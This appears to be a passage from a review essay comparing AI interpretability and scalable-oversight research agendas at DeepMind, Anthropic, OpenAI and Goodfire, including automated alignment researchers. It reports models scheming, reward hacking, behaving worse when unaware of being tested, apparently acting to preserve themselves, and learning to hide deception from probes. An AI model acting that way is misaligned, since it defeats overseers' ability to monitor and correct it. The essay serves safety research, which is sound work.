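Dario Amodei considered interpretability research urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If that was right, the company had found about 3% of them. He wanted governments to restrict chip exports to China so that democratic countries could use part of a one- or two-year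 lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

### DeepMind turns to smaller problems

In a December 2025 post, Smith, Nanda and six colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. They had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They also thought models had become much more interesting to study, because newer ones, unlike earlier ones, showed signs of scheming, reward hacking and awareness of being tested.

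The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but kept using them to find things nobody had thought to look for. It also kept experimenting on models' internals. The main addition was a rule that each project should show results on a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for the one researchers ultimately care about. Examples include finding a hidden goal that somebody else has trained into a model and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people.

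The rule came from the team's experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them, judging each new design by how closely it reconstructed activations and how few features it needed. The scores improved, but Smith and colleagues wrote that, while perfect reconstruction would be fantastic, it was unclear how a smaller error related to an SAE's usefulness. The team learned far more from testing SAEs on actual tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, where ordinary probes did better.

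Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that interpretability can be useful even when researchers don't understand most of what is happening in a model. The model's rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it rose to roughly 8% when researchers used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better despite years of investment. The researchers did have to check for side effects of the steering.

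Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a similar project, in which his team investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and concluded that it was "just really confused". Such a finding is useful to a company deciding how concerned to be about a model's behavior.

A proxy task can also mislead. The team's own example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could get full marks on a benchmark and still miss every strategic deception. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who try to pursue both understanding and measurable results end up pursuing only the results. It cites natural language autoencoders, which can invent the thoughts an auditor is trying to monitor and don't show which part of an activation led to a description.

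One commenter on Smith's post also raised Ngo's point that nobody can predict the uses of a great discovery, and thought that considering only plans likely to work within ten years would steer people away from such discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, and that some people sincerely believe such steps can substantially reduce the risk from AI and have not given up. Both could be right about science in general, where great discoveries and modest steps have rarely had to meet a deadline.

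### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself and not his team, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after DeepMind's announcement. He compared current methods to debugging a program by printing messages as it runs. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and she may form a confused picture of the program. When she switches to a debugger, which lets her inspect the running program directly, she often finds several false assumptions at once.

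He also argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and that a fix nobody understands could stop working at any time. Researchers who know why a method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

Gao also argued that ambitious research does have good feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's real activations with ones simulated from its explanation and check whether the model gets worse, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behavior remains. The strictest versions of these tests currently give every technique "a score of precisely zero", so researchers use weaker versions and try to progress to stricter ones. Gao saw this as plenty of room for measurable progress, though a pessimist could take the zeros as a sign that the goal is far away.

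In 2022, researchers explained one simple language behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left out the MLP layers. Gao's team later explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person could often fully understand one of these circuits in a day. However, the team had trained new models to have sparse connections, whereas the 2022 researchers had studied an existing model. Gao guessed that the method could extend to existing models. He hoped first for a fully interpretable GPT-1, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

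A commenter pressed him on what full understanding would mean. No one person can hold enough detail to answer every possible question about a model. A researcher might answer one question at a time, looking up what she needs, but to be certain of her answer she would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires all the detail. If she settles for a well-supported answer, the project is hard to distinguish from what DeepMind calls pragmatic. Even that may be difficult, because when she disables one part of a network, other parts often compensate, and she may wrongly conclude that the disabled part did nothing.

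The best reply in the discussion warned again that training against a probe could teach a model to hide its deception. A deeper explanation of the deception could help a company correct its cause, and might be harder for a model to learn to evade. The commenter still wanted both kinds of research, and considered an ambitious project promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labor.

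### Anthropic changes course

Anthropic's team kept the ambitious goal for longer. According to Lindsey, it had mainly aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how these produce behavior. Over 2026 it moved substantially toward research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It still does basic science, particularly on how models think and generalize, but no longer expects every useful account to start from the smallest components.

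The two companies had overlapping reasons but weighed them differently. DeepMind's team stressed its disappointment with what the older methods had achieved. Lindsey stresses that the need for interpretability has grown, because models do more reasoning without writing it down and have been involved in real incidents that need explaining. He also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, so that developers can avoid some problems instead of finding them later.

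This change fits Amodei's target, which was to detect problems and didn't require a complete explanation of a model. A team that builds monitors may reach it sooner than one that catalogs components. But in December 2026, Anthropic still seemed some way off. Its best published auditing agents without access to training data found a hidden objective in about one attempt in seven, and Lindsey doesn't consider the monitors now in production reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. "By 2027" could be read as allowing another year. Amodei also didn't define "reliably" or "most", so Anthropic could meet the target on one test and miss it badly on another.

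### What should the next researcher work on?

These teams disagree less than they appear to in their essays. DeepMind's team calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't think it should stop. Gao's critic also wanted it included in the overall research effort. They differ mainly over what one additional researcher should do, which depends on how soon her work could be useful and what else has to go right. The table gives a rough comparison as of December 2026.

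| Work | Readiness | Main cost | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and steering | In use | Good examples to learn from | Whether they work on unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior |
| Translating activations into text | In use, with unreliable details | Computing power | How to tell true descriptions from invented ones |
| Full reverse-engineering | Small models and single behaviors | Years of research | How to do it for a leading model |
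| AI critics and debate | Useful on some checkable tasks | Extra model runs and human checking | Whether they work without an answer key |
| Theory of debate | Proofs under strong assumptions | A few specialists' time | Whether training produces the honest strategy |

In an essay on controlling AI systems' motives, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared the two strategies by how executable they are, meaning how close people are to knowing concretely what to do and mainly lacking the resources to do it. He thought many scalable oversight schemes were much closer to this than plans to use interpretability to read a model's motives, let alone rewrite them. The interpretability plans tend to depend on a breakthrough or on help from future AI systems. He thought oversight had significant open questions too.

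That judgment still looks right for the kind of interpretability he had in mind. A company can set up a critic model this month, whereas nobody can open a leading model and edit its goals. But being able to use scalable oversight now doesn't mean it will work. Debate has had mixed results, and good grades wouldn't show what a model would do if it had a real chance to seize power. Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty, since nobody can safely run that test. Reading a model's motives would help more here than better grades, even though it is further from being practical.

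The comparison also changes for less ambitious kinds of interpretability, such as probes. A probe is at least as ready to use as debate, and much cheaper. Nanda insists on cheap monitoring because a check that doubles the cost of running Gemini would double Google's budget for it. But debate can supply a training signal for difficult work, which a probe can't. A company that has neither should probably begin with a few probes, then spend most of its effort on grading, where it has no cheap substitute.

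The time left also matters. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the systems she worries about will arrive within three years, a 30% chance that they will arrive in three to ten years, and a 20% chance that they will arrive later. A three-year project would be ready in time in half of these cases and a ten-year project in only a fifth, so the longer project would have to be 2.5 times as valuable when finished to be an equally good choice. If she expects the three-year tool to stop working on systems that arrive after year ten, it helps in only 30% of cases, and the longer project has to be only 1.5 times as valuable. Gao's argument about durability is therefore somewhat relevant even for people who expect little time.

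DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It gives extra weight to the next two to five because it thinks its help would matter most in the most urgent scenarios. It also tries to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks before looking for a task that could test the results.

Nanda prefers a portfolio of approaches. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to think interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a "medium big deal". He doesn't want companies to cut their investment in it. He expects interpretability to help most after a model has been trained, when people test and monitor the model and investigate what went wrong.

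A portfolio doesn't have to give every approach an equal share, and the first few people in a neglected area can make a large difference. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. Ten more would have increased that number by a sixth to a third. Anthropic's change of direction will have moved more people into this area since then, which strengthens the case for someone else continuing Gao's agenda.

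Some research could help both strategies at once. Nanda's example is a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Researchers found positions that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters couldn't, identified a concept the program was using, and built lessons to teach the grandmasters that concept. The grandmasters, who included former world champions, said they had learned something new. If overseers could learn a model's concepts this way, they could judge more of its work themselves. Nanda knows of no other case in which people have extracted superhuman knowledge from a model. The study took a lot of effort, and chess is easier than most subjects because a player can check whether a move wins.

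Research on the theory of oversight is a longer-term bet. Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, which focuses on this theory, expects companies to rely on some version of scalable oversight when they face superintelligence. Nobody yet has a version with guarantees that hold in real training. If companies are going to depend on scalable oversight this heavily, it makes sense for someone to find out when it fails.

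Additional theoretical work is also inexpensive because it needs little computing power. A few careful readers can contribute a great deal, as the repair of prover-estimator debate's main theorem showed. Experiments will still be necessary, even with more theorists.

### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

Companies are also interested in interpretability for commercial reasons. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that neurons are already legible. The talks are a sign of demand even if they don't lead to a deal, but they are much weaker evidence that Cammarata is right, since a company might reasonably pay to investigate an idea that will probably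 fail.

In *intentional design*, Goodfire says it wants to use interpretability to steer training, as well as to inspect finished models. It compares current practice to steering a speeding bus with a wheel that isn't properly connected, while looking in a fogged-up rear-view mirror once every few hours. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to want more control over what a model learns, so this kind of interpretability may attract money that a safety audit wouldn't.

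That money could pay for tools that auditors need too, but it could also encourage developers to train on the same internal signals they use to check for deception. Safety research funders might therefore do more good by paying for what customers have little reason to buy, such as tests of whether an internal signal still works after developers have trained against it.

### When AI agents do the research

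So far this comparison has treated researchers' time as the scarce resource. That may not last. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten problems out of small models. (A later version has a more cautious title, which drops "reliably" and specifies "well-characterized" failures.)

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing each proposed method before seeing its results, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and shared what they learned. A separate program then calculated how much each method had closed the gap between the starting score and a perfect score on each benchmark, much like the PGR in weak-to-strong experiments.

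The agents' score on each problem was the geometric mean of their improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unchanged scored zero. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' leading method overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

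The agents' lead over the human researchers is smaller than it sounds. The 28 researchers each submitted one or two written ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing results, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct contest. They see the comparison as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find.

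The difference in price is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a researcher was paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. At these prices, tuning a fix for a well-measured problem is probably a poor use of a researcher's time.

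Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) distinguishes measuring common alignment failures, for which benchmarks exist, from measuring the success of alignment research, which it calls "enormously challenging". It is unclear how far success on benchmarks extends beyond the failures they measure, because a model can pass every benchmark for deception and still deceive people in a way that none of them covers.

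Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warned in 2026 about the tasks that lack such measures. As Chen and colleagues summarize their argument, when people have to judge an automated researcher's work themselves, it can be dangerous even without bad intentions, because their judgment is flawed and they can miss its errors. If it produces a persuasive but mistaken argument that a new oversight method is safe, and the reviewers share its mistake, a company could use the method with more confidence than before.

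In his essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith is most hopeful about work that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science in this respect, and people have a fairly good record of judging ordinary science. He is more worried about conceptual questions, where the main test is whether people find an argument convincing after thinking about it.

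Both strategies include work on each side of his distinction. An agent can test a neuron's description or a proposed circuit by running the network, so ambitious interpretability may benefit more from automation than its slow progress so far suggests. A proof about debate is also relatively safe to accept from an untrusted system if someone can check each step. But people would still have to decide whether the proof's assumptions fit a real model, and whether a circuit that passes its tests has left out something important.

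Automation also gives people new reasons to want both strategies. Carlsmith separates judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. When a colleague presents a result, people examine it, but they also rely on knowing that she was probably trying to get it right. When the researcher is an AI, scalable oversight can help people judge the research itself. Interpretability might one day help them judge the process, by showing whether the AI was trying to do good research or only to produce something reviewers would approve.

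He suggests using agents first on research that people can check. The agents could run thousands of experiments on oversight, generalization and detecting scheming, and people could then use the improved methods to judge the agents' conceptual work. This seems sensible as long as the improvements carry over, but the weak-to-strong method that Wen and Qiu tried on a production model made no clear difference. People's time may be best spent building harder tests that would expose such failures early, including tests with realistic sabotage and no answer key.

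Even a trustworthy automated researcher would have to compete for computing power with teams making models more capable. Carlsmith lists too little time and too little investment among the most serious ways the plan could fail, and says he has no clever answer to either. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power it was promised.
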